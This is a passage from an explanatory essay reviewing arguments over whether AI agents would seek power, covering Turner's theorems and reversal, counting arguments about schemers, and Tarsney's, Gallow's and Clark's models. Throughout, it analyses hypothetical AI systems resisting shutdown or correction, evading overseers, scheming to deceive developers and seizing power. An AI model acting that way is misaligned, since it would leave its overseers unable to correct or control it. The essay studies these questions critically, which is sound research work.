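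Turner's best answer was that a theorist can predict what a capable agent will *not* do. He couldn't say how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he could say that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that an agent would achieve most goals better by staying on, a very capable agent can see it too, and it only needs a plan that beats being off, not the best plan. Turner accepted that this reasoning has limits. If the laws of physics turned anyone who carried out some convoluted series of actions into a god, nearly every optimal agent would carry them out at once. It would be silly to predict that of a real agent, which would have no way to find the series.

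This deals fairly well with the cheat sheet, and Turner's later theorem with Tadepalli, which doesn't assume optimality, makes it stronger. But the chess example works because everyone knows that Kasparov wants to win. When nobody knows what an AI system wants, a prediction that it will avoid shutdown has to rest on the claim that most possible goals favour staying on.

Ngo finally objected that instrumental convergence is about how systems behave after training, when they pursue whatever goals they have learned, and that the goals they might learn are very different from the reward functions developers might write. He imagined a case in which neural networks are very good at learning rules of conduct and very bad at learning to plan towards outcomes. Training on almost any reward function would then produce an agent that performs well but has no convergent instrumental goals. Turner agreed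 that this was important. He concluded that the theorems show what a superintelligent system won't do if its learned goal matches its training reward. He remained highly sceptical that the theory could make anyone's reasoning worse.

### Turner's reversal

Turner's thesis still went well beyond that proviso. In the abstract, he infers from the theorems that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most of the goals it could have conflict with human ones (Turner 2022). He is inferring the probability that an actual agent will resist from the share of possible goals that conflict with ours, and nearly all the later criticism concerns that step.

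Within a year, Turner had turned against his own work. In May 2023 he added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post presenting the theory to other alignment researchers. He called the post beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward functions do, and that he expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had first absorbed his later essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He also added a note to his exchange with Ngo, saying that he had been very wrong to disagree and that failing to listen had made his work far less useful. Elsewhere he told Victoria Krakovna, whose theorem builds on his, that he regretted each of the thousands of hours he had spent on power-seeking research and sometimes fantasised about retracting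 one or both papers.

His main reason concerns what reward does during training. Most reinforcement learning on large models uses policy-gradient methods. The network gives each possible action a probability and tries one. It then receives a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's internal settings to make that action more or less likely in future. In the simplest version, an algorithm from 1992 called REINFORCE, the adjustment is

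change in settings = learning rate × reward × (the direction that makes the action more likely).

If a training formula changes the network in proportion to the reward times the learning rate, a reward of 2 with a learning rate of 0.05 has the same effect as a reward of 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. Newer methods usually subtract an expected reward first, but the reward still controls how strongly each experience changes the network. The formula doesn't require the trained network to represent reward internally or to pursue it.

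Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) disputes Bostrom's claim that reinforcement learning typically creates systems that seek to maximise a reward signal. Turner calls this nonsense and says that nobody has ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally does so. He blames the idea for tens of thousands of wasted hours across the field, including the time he spent proving power-seeking theorems. In a footnote he describes himself as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and lists his 2021 and 2022 papers as his two contributions. In his 2023 warning, he had been less critical of the 2022 paper, saying that it treated reward functions more realistically.

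Some commenters on the essay thought Turner had overcorrected. One cited AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Given enough time, the search converges on whatever actually wins, so the commenter saw the network as only a shortcut and reward as the real target. Turner answered that AlphaZero was still extremely good without the search, so most of its strength must lie in the network. Another commenter doubted that the field had studied optimal agents for so long because people misunderstood the formula. This commenter thought people had come to treat "trained to score well" as "scores as well as possible", partly because optimal agents are easier to reason about and partly because the most impressive systems of the mid-2010s did contain a component that searched for high-scoring actions.

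In the most important reply, a commenter asked about training a powerful system for a very long time on tasks with graded outcomes, until it learns to pursue specific outcomes in a wide variety of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency may well produce it, and the agency may be broad in scope. He had excluded such systems from his essay at the outset. The essay disputed the claim that developers would get a scheming AI merely by scaling up text prediction and adding light training on human feedback. Developers have since moved a long way towards the kind of training that worried the commenter, so the essay covers less of current practice than it did in early 2024.

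Turner still considers the theorems correct, and he thinks we can learn something interesting from them about an agent's internal utility function, meaning the values by which it ranks outcomes when it plans. This matters because, if training does produce a system that plans in this way, the system's own ranking can replace the reward function in the proof, and the point about reward and learning rates no longer helps the critics. They then have to argue about which rankings training produces.

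### Values that an agent could easily have had

The philosopher David Thorstad makes that argument without relying on any facts about reinforcement learning. He imagines an agent in an environment with eight states: a shutdown state, a starting point and two rooms of three states each. The agent assigns 3 to shutdown, 0 to the starting point, 0, 2 and 2 to the states in the left room, and 0, 1 and 1 to those in the right room. Shutdown has the highest value, so the agent shuts itself down. If the 3 is swapped with the last 1, the agent goes to the right room, and if it is swapped with a 2, the agent goes left. Most rearrangements lead away from shutdown, as the theorem requires.

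Thorstad calls facts about rearrangements of an agent's values "motivationally inert", because the agent acts on the values it has. The rearrangements become relevant only if we also assume that the agent could easily have had one of them instead. Under that assumption, an agent that seeks shutdown does so by luck, and developers who train many similar agents should expect most of them not to seek it.

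Thorstad tests the idea on himself. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her, but he doesn't think he could easily have had those values, even with different parents and a different upbringing. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 doesn't change this or make him more dangerous, but it raises the share of the orbit that favours crime from half to three quarters. The four values can be assigned to the four actions in 24 ways, and helping comes out best in only six of them. Three quarters of the orbit also favoured staying on in the shutdown example.

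He argues that an intelligent agent that seeks shutdown may be in the same position. It could conclude that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity even if its training data and capacity for moral learning were far from perfect.

The comparison is persuasive when the alternatives to shutdown are terrible, as Thorstad asks his readers to imagine, but much less so when they are ordinary. There is nothing morally wrong with a system preferring sorting the post to being off, so good moral learning wouldn't prevent that preference. Training might even encourage it, since developers mostly reward systems for finishing tasks. Thorstad has a better case against predictions of takeover than against predictions that systems will sometimes resist being turned off.

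He also assumes that training works at least roughly as well on artificial agents as a decent upbringing does on people. He would probably accept that this is an assumption, since he concludes that without assumptions about how an agent learns and where it trains, nobody can infer what it will do from what most value functions favour.

### Most functions that fit the data are useless

Thorstad's argument shows that the count *could* be a bad guide. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that a count of the same form has already failed in practice. They are responding to Joe Carlsmith's suggestion that training might be more likely to produce schemers, which are AI systems that behave well to deceive their developers while pursuing some other goal. His reason was that many different goals could motivate a schemer, while only fairly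 specific ones would make a system behave well for its own sake.

Belrose and Pope apply this reasoning to a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million (10,000 × 10,000) pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. A function can assign any of those sums to each pair, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million possible functions, a number with about 430 million digits. Ethan Caballero and colleagues trained a network on only 992 of these problems. Those examples don't constrain the other 99,999,008 answers, so the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly still has about 430 million digits.

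Almost all the functions that fit the network's 992 training examples are very bad at addition. One drawn at random would give the right answer to a new problem one time in 19,999, so it would get about 5,000 of the remaining problems right and almost 100 million wrong. The share of functions that get even half of them right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to calculate. Yet the trained network generalised to problems it had never seen. If the number of functions were a guide to the results of training, it should have memorised its examples and learned nothing else.

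Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but are useless on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding a network for failing on examples outside its training set. They obtained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. In one experiment of this kind, ordinary training produced a network with 98.5 per cent accuracy on new examples, even though it was surrounded by others that fitted the training data almost perfectly and scored below 53 per cent on new examples. Wider networks can represent more functions, most of them bad, yet they usually generalise better than narrow ones.

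Turner has an example that involves goals, which a defender of the theorems could hope behave differently from addition. He and some colleagues studied a network that controlled a mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. A vast number of goals fit that training perfectly, because a goal only has to match it in the training mazes and can take any form elsewhere. One of them would send the mouse to the bottom left of every new maze. In new mazes, the network actually headed for the top right and sometimes went after the cheese. This behavior would be very unlikely if the goal were drawn at random from all those that fit the training, as in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. Turner had predicted something like it from a rough idea that networks pick up motivations related to whatever accompanied reward in the past.

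Krakovna agreed that the set of compatible goals can't predict behaviour in general. She said it could still predict power-seeking, and that she would expect a system with the motivations Turner described to seek power to some extent too. She may well be right, but her expectation depends on a view about which motivations training produces and what would serve them, not on the number of compatible goals.

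A similar result comes from CoinRun, a game where an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. When the coin was placed at random in just a couple of per cent of the training levels, the agent learned to collect it, even though a huge number of strange goals would also have fitted those levels.

One reader of Belrose and Pope objected that they were judging with hindsight. Overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples, used to be a serious problem, and people worked hard on techniques to avoid it. The reader argued that nobody has yet done the same for scheming, so it is still reasonable to expect trouble. The objection has some merit as a warning against complacency, but it doesn't justify predicting behaviour by counting functions. The number of functions that fit 992 sums was the same before and after those techniques existed, so it can't explain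 why some networks memorise and others generalise.

### Counting something other than functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had defended a counting argument for deceptive AI, agreed that counting functions gives the wrong answer. He said people should instead count the ways of *implementing* a function. In a neural network, each way is a setting of the parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Many different settings produce exactly the same behaviour, and far more settings produce some behaviours than others.

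He illustrated this with a program that has to fit some points on a straight line. Many programs draw the line, even though there seems to be only one way to continue it and countless ways to memorise the points and behave arbitrarily elsewhere. Anyone can take the shortest program that draws the line and fill the rest of the available space with junk.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose every program is 100 bits long and drawing the line takes 20 of them. The other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs draw the line. Suppose also that memorising the points takes 30 bits and specifying what to output everywhere else takes another 40. There are then 2^40 different memorising functions, roughly a trillion, but each leaves only 30 bits free, so together they account for 2^70 programs. The line therefore has 1,024 times as many programs as all trillion memorising functions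 combined.

The corrected count therefore predicts that networks generalise, and the objection from addition no longer applies to it. It is less clear whether the count still supports any worry about goals. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks that it does. "The goal is" takes fewer words to write than "the goal is helpfulness", and if a specification stops after "is", whatever junk comes next becomes the goal. Few random fillings would be goals that humans like. But his argument assumes a system that already plans well and understands that it is in training. Such a system would give the right answers whatever its goal was, so its good behaviour would reveal nothing about the goal. Byrnes accepts that counting gives negligible evidence if there are other reasons to set that kind of scheming aside. He doesn't think CoinRun agents are capable of scheming, and he isn't sure that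 it is a good way to think about the best language models.

An opponent in the same discussion asked why the argument doesn't also rule out everything deep learning does well. Language models that learn to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages, even though a great many other behaviors would fit the English examples equally well.

Nobody has done the count that Hubinger recommends. He said that researchers don't understand the parameter space well enough to do it effectively, and Turner agrees. According to Turner, a repaired argument would have to establish what volume of parameter space leads to scheming and what volume doesn't, which is much harder than counting functions. A researcher who could answer such questions could probably also make fundamental contributions to the theory of why deep learning generalises.

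Belrose and Pope reject counting arguments of every kind. They trace them to the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give each the same probability. But the resulting probabilities depend on how people divide up the outcomes. Treating every resting angle of a falling die as equally likely would be a mistake, because a die practically never stops on a corner. And if the only two outcomes are that an event happens or doesn't, the rule gives every event a probability of one half. Some philosophers try to save the principle by applying it only to the possibilities that are most fundamental in explaining the others. Goals would qualify if an AI system stored its goal in one part and had a separate part that would pursue any goal stored there.

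Belrose and Pope think this is an unlikely design. A system that could serve any goal would have to store a lot of information that its current goal doesn't need, and engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for its task. They see a goal mostly as a convenient description of how a system behaves. Their view challenges the part of the theory that Turner still defends, because an internal utility function is much like the contents of a goal slot. They add that even knowing a system's explicit internal objective may not help much in predicting what it will do. Suppose a hospital's planning system asks a language model for many possible plans and chooses the one that seems least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. As the number of plans grows, they expect the system to propose something absurd, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating, not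 to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

The hospital example makes it plausible that a system can contain an objective without cunningly pursuing it. But the hospital system only picks from a list and can't work towards its objective over many steps, which is the ability that matters for power-seeking. Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming that emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their evidence doesn't justify such a low figure. Showing that a count is uninformative removes one reason to expect schemers, but the probability still depends on any other reasons there are.

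### Which measure over goals would do

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the standard counting argument as conditional. If the space being drawn from contains many more Xs than Ys, then X is much more likely, as long as there is no strong reason to expect Y.

A defender of this kind of default reasoning once gave the example of the most distant Earth-sized planet in the galaxy. Nobody has seen it, but we can be confident that its continents don't have the same outlines as Earth's, because continents can have so many other shapes. This reasoning is sound because nothing about planet formation favours Earth's outlines. Training, however, is designed to favour some behaviours over others. It may do this badly or favour the wrong ones, but there is little reason to expect it to make all goals equally likely.

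Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal policies to learned ones to future work. That step requires a measure on the orbit, meaning the probability that a particular training process will produce each arrangement of the rewards. The process includes the network's design, its starting settings, the data and everything else that affects the result. If every arrangement is equally probable, whatever holds for most of the orbit will probably hold for the arrangement that training produces. The inference can also hold when the probabilities are somewhat unequal, and the four-outcome example shows how unequal they can be.

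Off ranks highest in 6 of that example's 24 arrangements, and the agent shuts down only in those. Now suppose that developers work hard to teach the system to accept shutdown, and that each of those 6 arrangements becomes 12 times as likely as each of the other 18. The 6 then have a combined weight of 72, and the others a combined weight of 18. The agent now shuts down with a probability of 72/90, or 80 per cent, even though the orbit is unchanged and 18 of its 24 members still favour continuing.

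More generally, if there are n alternatives to off, and each arrangement with off on top is k times as likely as each of the others, the probability of continuing is n/(n + k). Off is therefore more likely than continuing when k is greater than n.

| How likely each arrangement with off on top is, relative to each of the others | Chance of continuing with 3 alternatives | Chance of continuing with 99 alternatives |
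|---|---|---|
| One third as likely | 90% | 99.7% |
| Equally likely | 75% | 99% |
| 3 times as likely | 50% | 97% |
| 12 times as likely | 20% | 89% |

Developers who reward a system only for finishing tasks may make it less likely to prefer being off to every other outcome than a count that weights all preference orderings equally would suggest. Uneven weights can therefore make the danger larger than the theorem's fraction, as in this case, or smaller.

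The 2021 theorem covers uneven distributions, but only by making a claim about most rearrangements of them. The twelvefold preference in the example could favour off, A, B or C. In three of those four cases the agent is more likely to continue, so "most" versions of the distribution still favour continuing. But developers who have trained a system to accept shutdown have one particular version, and they know something about which one it is.

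A large enough number of alternatives will outweigh any training, as the right-hand column seems to show, only if every new alternative adds to the total probability of continuing. Adding crimes to Thorstad's list doesn't do this. If training has produced an 80 per cent chance that the system ranks "off" highest whatever else is available, then dividing the other 20 per cent among 99 alternatives instead of three leaves the 80 per cent unchanged.

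Whether a real system would become less willing to shut down when given more options depends on what it has learned. If it has only learned to value being off fairly highly, 99 unfamiliar outcomes give it 99 chances to find something it values more. Extra options would make no difference to a system that has learned to comply with a shutdown instruction regardless of what it would be giving up. Developers could test for this by offering a system more alternatives, and more attractive ones, and checking whether it becomes less willing to shut down.

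## The case that the tendency is real but predicts little

The philosophers Christian Tarsney and J. Dmitri Gallow each assume, for the sake of argument, that the critics are wrong about training and that nobody can do better than to treat an AI system's goals as random. They then ask how much anyone could predict about what the system will do. Using more general models than those behind the theorems, they both find a real tendency to keep options open, but think it often gives little guidance on what an agent will do.

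### Power as a range of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in a final outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice point, so it gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. The agent's utility function assigns each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the agent follows the strategy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The model has no step-by-step rewards and no discounting.

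Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random from any distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must be symmetric, so swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely. It must be regular, meaning it doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions. And it must give zero probability to functions that value every outcome equally, because an agent with such a function has no goals.

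He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a ranking that places one branch above another, based on how a random agent chooses between the two. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to take the higher branch as the lower one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher branch, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1. Each claim has to hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

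Tarsney counts a branch as giving an agent more power when it offers a wider range of lotteries. He defines "wider" in four ways.

| Relation | When a branch gives more power than another | Strongest convergence proved |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers all the other branch's lotteries and some extra ones | Strict |
| Interiority | The other branch's lotteries lie inside its own, with room on every side | Absolute |
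| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after some relabelling of the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after some relabelling of the outcomes | Strict |

In the case of inclusion, the larger branch offers every lottery on the smaller one, so an agent never does worse by choosing it. Some utility functions rank one of the extra lotteries above everything on the smaller branch. This stays true if those functions change slightly, so regularity gives the group of such functions a probability above zero. Agents that gain nothing from the extra lotteries are indifferent and choose at random. Overall, agents therefore choose the larger branch more than half the time.

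Interiority gives a stronger result. The larger branch always has a lottery that improves on the agent's favourite from the smaller branch by moving a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. So every agent that prefers some outcomes to others takes the larger branch, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money and computing power work roughly like this, though he admits that the comparison is highly idealised.

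Relabelling lets the relations cover more choices, but it can also remove the tendency. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up leads to a lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the names of the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into one of the two from going down, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down. Both preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to go down than up.

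Survival counts as power by inclusion if a living agent can always do nothing and get the same lottery it would have got by being destroyed. Free information also counts, or at least never narrows the agent's range of options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. The small shutdown environment fits only if an agent that continues can still switch itself off later. Otherwise its options don't include "off", and Tarsney's comparison has to use relabelling.

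### Direction and size

Strict convergence establishes which option a random agent is more likely to choose, but not how much more likely that choice is or how much the agent would give up to make it.

Most agents can choose more power even when none of them gains much from it. Suppose an agent must choose between two branches, and only one of three tasks will get done: sorting the post, watering a garden or counting sheep. The first branch gives each task a one in three chance. The second offers the same lottery but also lets the agent raise the chance of sorting the post to 34 per cent, leaving 33 per cent for each of the others. If the utilities are independent and uniform, half of all agents value sorting the post above the average of the other two tasks, so they take the second branch. The rest are indifferent and choose at random. Three quarters therefore choose more power, the same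 proportion that continued in the shutdown environment. Yet no agent gains more than 0.7 per cent of the difference between its best and worst outcomes, so none would give up much for the extra option.

Tarsney makes no claims about the size of the tendency beyond the absolute result. He also thinks exact figures may matter less than they seem to, since even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming. He would most like to know how often such an agent would seek power when it was unlikely to succeed and had much to lose by failing. Answering that requires a well-motivated distribution over goals and an account of the downsides and risks of seeking power.

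### Options that power cannot rank

Real choices usually close some possibilities and open others, so the four relations may all fail to apply. Tarsney proves that no other definition of power can cover all the cases they miss. His proof compares the ability to rule out one outcome with the ability to make one outcome more likely.

On the "veto" branch, the agent rules out one of the three tasks, and each of the other two has a 50 per cent chance. On the "boost" branch, it picks one task and gives it a 60 per cent chance, leaving 20 per cent for each of the others. Neither branch includes the other, even after relabelling, because the veto branch can't raise any task to 60 per cent and the boost branch can't bring any task below 20 per cent.

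An agent that values two tasks at 1 and the third at 0 prefers the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.8. An agent that values one task at 1 and the others at 0 prefers the boost, which gives it 0.6 instead of 0.5. More generally, if the best task is worth 1 and the worst 0, the veto is better exactly when the remaining task is worth more than 1/3.

Which branch more agents choose depends on how utilities are distributed. If utilities are independent and uniform, two thirds of agents choose the veto. If each utility is the cube of a uniform draw, so that most outcomes are worth very little, about 43 per cent do. Both distributions are symmetric and regular. Tarsney shows that other permitted distributions can make the probability of choosing the veto arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so neither ranking of the two branches can be even weakly convergent.

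Tarsney considers a measure that can still rank them. It takes every set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent can give each set, and averages the results. The veto branch scores about 0.69 and the boost branch 0.65. But a population of hard-to-please agents would mostly choose the boost, so a higher score on this measure doesn't predict what random agents will choose.

In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argue that almost anyone would accept an easy $10 million, but many people would avoid becoming President of the United States. A president has enormous control over people and money but can't easily play professional baseball or escape the press. Levinstein and Rushing expect a capable AI system to position itself to achieve its goal as circumstances change. They are much less sure that this would lead it to take control of resources that matter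 to humanity, and they put the probability of power-seeking that threatens humanity's existence at 25 per cent.

### When absolute power is within reach

Tarsney thinks convergence is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than that. Because expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He allows for exceptions when an agent's prospects are already very good or when seeking power has serious downsides. He also expects convergence to be much less predictive in a world like ours, where many agents compete and none can hope for anything close to absolute power.

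An agent usually has to decide whether to try for absolute power knowing that it might fail. Suppose success brings its favourite outcome, worth 1, and failure brings its worst, worth 0. Let p be the chance of success and v the expected utility of not trying. The agent tries when p is greater than v. With even odds of success, an agent with good prospects, at v = 0.9, doesn't try, while one with poor prospects, at v = 0.1, does. Telling these agents apart requires knowing something about their goals and circumstances. As p approaches 1, fewer agents are content enough to hold back, so Tarsney is right about agents that are almost sure to succeed. At modest odds, most of the uncertainty about whether an agent will try remains.

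Tarsney's argument also depends on what counts as an outcome. If a quiet life in which the agent never seized power counts as one, then an agent that has seized power can no longer bring it about. Tarsney acknowledges that absolute power may be impossible if outcomes are described finely enough.

Absolute power in his sense also doesn't have to come at anyone else's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings, and who would each give way if anyone suggested something else. Each of them has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves the question of when seeking power means disempowering others to later work.

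### Gallow's random desires

Gallow's model in *Instrumental Divergence* uses finely described outcomes from the start. Like Thorstad, he doubts that agents will pursue everything that would be useful to them, so he asks which actions would be rational for an agent with random desires, given each action's drawbacks and risks.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia that assigns a number to each way the world could turn out. These "worlds" include Sia's own actions, so no two actions can lead to the same one. Gallow's distribution over desires has three main features. Every world has the same average value. A value some distance above that average is as likely as one the same distance below it. Knowing how much Sia values some worlds doesn't help predict how much it values others.

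In a one-off decision, random desires are then equally likely to favour either of any two actions. The best action must beat every rival, so no action has a better than even chance of being the best. Gallow also proves that when n actions are available, each has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three actions and 12.5 per cent for four. He defines a "bias" as a chance greater than 1/n, and finds three such biases.

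One such tendency is towards actions that leave less to chance. If an action could lead to many different worlds, the good and bad ones tend to cancel out, so its expected utility is usually close to the average. An action with a certain result is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. Suppose one action has a single certain result, another has two equally likely results and a third has four. If the strength of the agent's desire for each result is drawn independently from the same bell curve, the chances of choosing these actions are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, the same figures Gallow uses to illustrate the effect. He sees no reason to think that gaining resources or improving one's own mind generally leaves less to chance, and the results of becoming much cleverer may be especially hard to foresee.

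Another bias is towards keeping one's desires. Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose a. Keeping them is better if either of the two worlds it could then choose is better than the one that follows the change. If the strengths of Sia's desires for the three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, this happens two thirds of the time. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the more general idea that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so failing to pursue it afterwards isn't irrational. This is a good objection to the general idea, but it doesn't undermine Gallow's result, which requires only that the agent judge a proposed change by its present desires.

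He also finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later. Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for another. If there are five prizes and their values are all drawn in the same way, today's prize is the best one time in five, so Sia waits four times in five. The arithmetic is the same as in the shutdown environment, where the off state had the highest reward in a quarter of the arrangements.

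Gallow warns against drawing strong conclusions from any of these figures. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to say either.

### Why survival is a special case

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that a bias towards later choices need not be a bias towards survival, even though a destroyed agent has no choices left. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one in six chance of dying. If Sia survives, it gets the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. There are eleven plans, from playing no rounds to playing all ten, and ten of them begin with a round of Russian roulette. If Sia commits to a plan at the outset and each is equally likely, it has a ten in eleven chance of starting by risking its life. An agent that decides one round at a time is more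 likely than this to start with the safe option, but Gallow still expects it to favour playing.

The game is contrived, because only an agent that risks death gets the extra choices. It is a counterexample to the claim that agents are biased towards survival in every situation, but it doesn't show whether they are biased that way in the ordinary choice between switching off now and carrying on.

In that choice, Gallow's assumptions favour continuing. Suppose shutdown has one fixed result, while continuing lets Sia choose among three plans. Sia prefers shutdown to any single plan half the time, so Sia prefers it to all three less than half the time, however uncertain their results are. If desires again follow identical bell curves and each plan has a certain result, Sia continues 75 per cent of the time. If each plan instead has four equally likely results, the figure drops to about 65 per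 cent.

With several plans on both sides, the direction of the bias can change too. When a reader suggested that most random goals would favour gaining control of the future, Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident of that. There may be more plans that involve gaining power, but their results may also be less predictable, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger.

### Where the two models disagree

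Tarsney and Gallow disagree about what an agent might care about. Tarsney's argument for survival treats being destroyed and being alive but doing nothing as ways of getting the same lottery. In Gallow's model, the two lead to different worlds, and Sia may much prefer one to the other. One action's lotteries then can't include another's, so inclusion and interiority never apply unless someone relabels the outcomes.

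Each choice has a drawback. If outcomes leave out how an agent got there, the agent can't object to seizing power in itself. But under Gallow's independence assumption, Sia could love one world and hate another that differs only in whether Sia paused for a second along the way. Agents built to get results probably value similar worlds similarly, which favours Tarsney's approach. If developers also train them to care about how they get those results, Gallow's approach captures something that Tarsney's leaves out. Tarsney replies that, to someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals, a dislike of seeking power is no more likely than a fondness for it. The tendency would then hold on balance, though it could never be absolute. That reply fails once people know something about the agent's training.

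In other respects, Tarsney and Gallow measure different things. Tarsney compares two branches and asks which one a random agent is more likely to take. Gallow's standard counts one of three actions as favoured if Sia chooses it 38 per cent of the time, even though Sia will probably do something else. Their symmetry conditions also differ, since Tarsney's concerns swapping utilities between outcomes and Gallow's concerns values above and below the average.

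Gallow's version would even settle the choice between the veto and the boost. It rules out populations in which most outcomes are worth very little, and it makes the value of the middle task as likely to be above the halfway point between worst and best as below it. The veto is the better choice if that value is at least a third of the way up, so it is better at least half the time. This doesn't contradict Tarsney, who claims only that ignorance of an agent's goals isn't enough to settle the choice.

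Both philosophers also use expected utility to decide whether a means serves a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, so a critic could question their use of expected utility too.

### An incentive without a distribution over goals

Aaron Kingsley Clark tries to avoid the dispute about distributions. In *The Veto Variable*, he replies to Gallow that people's power to override an AI system gives it an incentive that follows from its goal. An agent can achieve some goals only if it keeps running and keeps the same goal for some time. If people might stop the agent or change its goal, and doing so would hinder the original goal, the agent can expect to achieve less. Other things being equal, it therefore does better if people are less likely to intervene. Clark concedes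 that Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, but says he doesn't need one, because a goal like this already requires the agent to continue.

Clark calls his conclusion "nearly analytic", meaning that it almost follows from the definitions, so nearly everything depends on his assumptions. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that its goal doesn't itself require humans to exist and do well, and that it can't achieve the goal by handing the work to something else. Most importantly, he assumes that the agent doesn't expect human intervention to show it that its goal is wrong or to catch mistakes it would otherwise make.

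Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent would achieve 100 units of its goal without interruption, and that there is a 2 per cent chance of an intervention that reduces this by 50. The expected loss is 1 unit, so the agent would do worse by giving up 3 units to evade its overseers. If the overseers would also catch mistakes that would otherwise lose the agent 2 units on average, their power to intervene would give the agent a net benefit of 1 unit, and therefore a reason to protect that power.

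Clark accepts that he has established the direction of the tendency but not its size. Hardware failures and competing agents also threaten almost any long-running goal, and the threat from human intervention could be negligible by comparison. If a system behaves well, people have little reason to intervene, so its expected loss from intervention is close to zero and not worth much effort to avoid.

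His argument answers the complaint that the incentive depends on an arbitrary distribution over goals. But predicting how many AI systems will resist people still requires knowing how many have long-running goals and see no value in correction, and that depends on the distribution of goals that training produces.

### Adding a hostile environment

Assuming more about the environment could strengthen the prediction too. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects that the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne haven't shown that extremely powerful AI systems would enter destructive conflict with humanity. In reply, the three accept that some traditional convergence arguments may fail if nobody knows anything about the systems' goals. They suggest looking at how people might treat the systems. Developers might keep destroying AI systems and replacing them with better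 ones, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals.

In the earlier calculation, such treatment lowers v, the expected utility of not trying for power. An agent with v at 0.9 needs a better than 90 per cent chance of success before it makes an attempt. If bad treatment reduces v to 0.2, a 25 per cent chance is enough, even though the agent's goals haven't changed.

Cappelen and colleagues split the risk into three probabilities: that an AI system will seek power and self-preservation, that humanity will treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe will follow if both happen. With illustrative values of 50, 20 and 30 per cent, the combined probability would be 3 per cent. That would be enough, since they need convergence only to lower the probability that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. But they still need an estimate of how likely a trained system is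 to seek power, and neither Tarsney's model nor Gallow's provides one.

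## What a single simplified model can teach about the world

Economists and biologists often work with models that nobody believes are accurate, and philosophers of science disagree about what we can learn from them. The same question applies to the power-seeking theorems, since an agent in a small finite environment bears little resemblance to a trained AI system. A model like this might refute the claim that something is impossible, suggest a mechanism, or support a prediction. Supporting a prediction requires far more knowledge of the real system than refuting a claim of impossibility does, and much of the disagreement about the 2021 theorem comes from confusing the two.

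### What Akerlof proved about used cars

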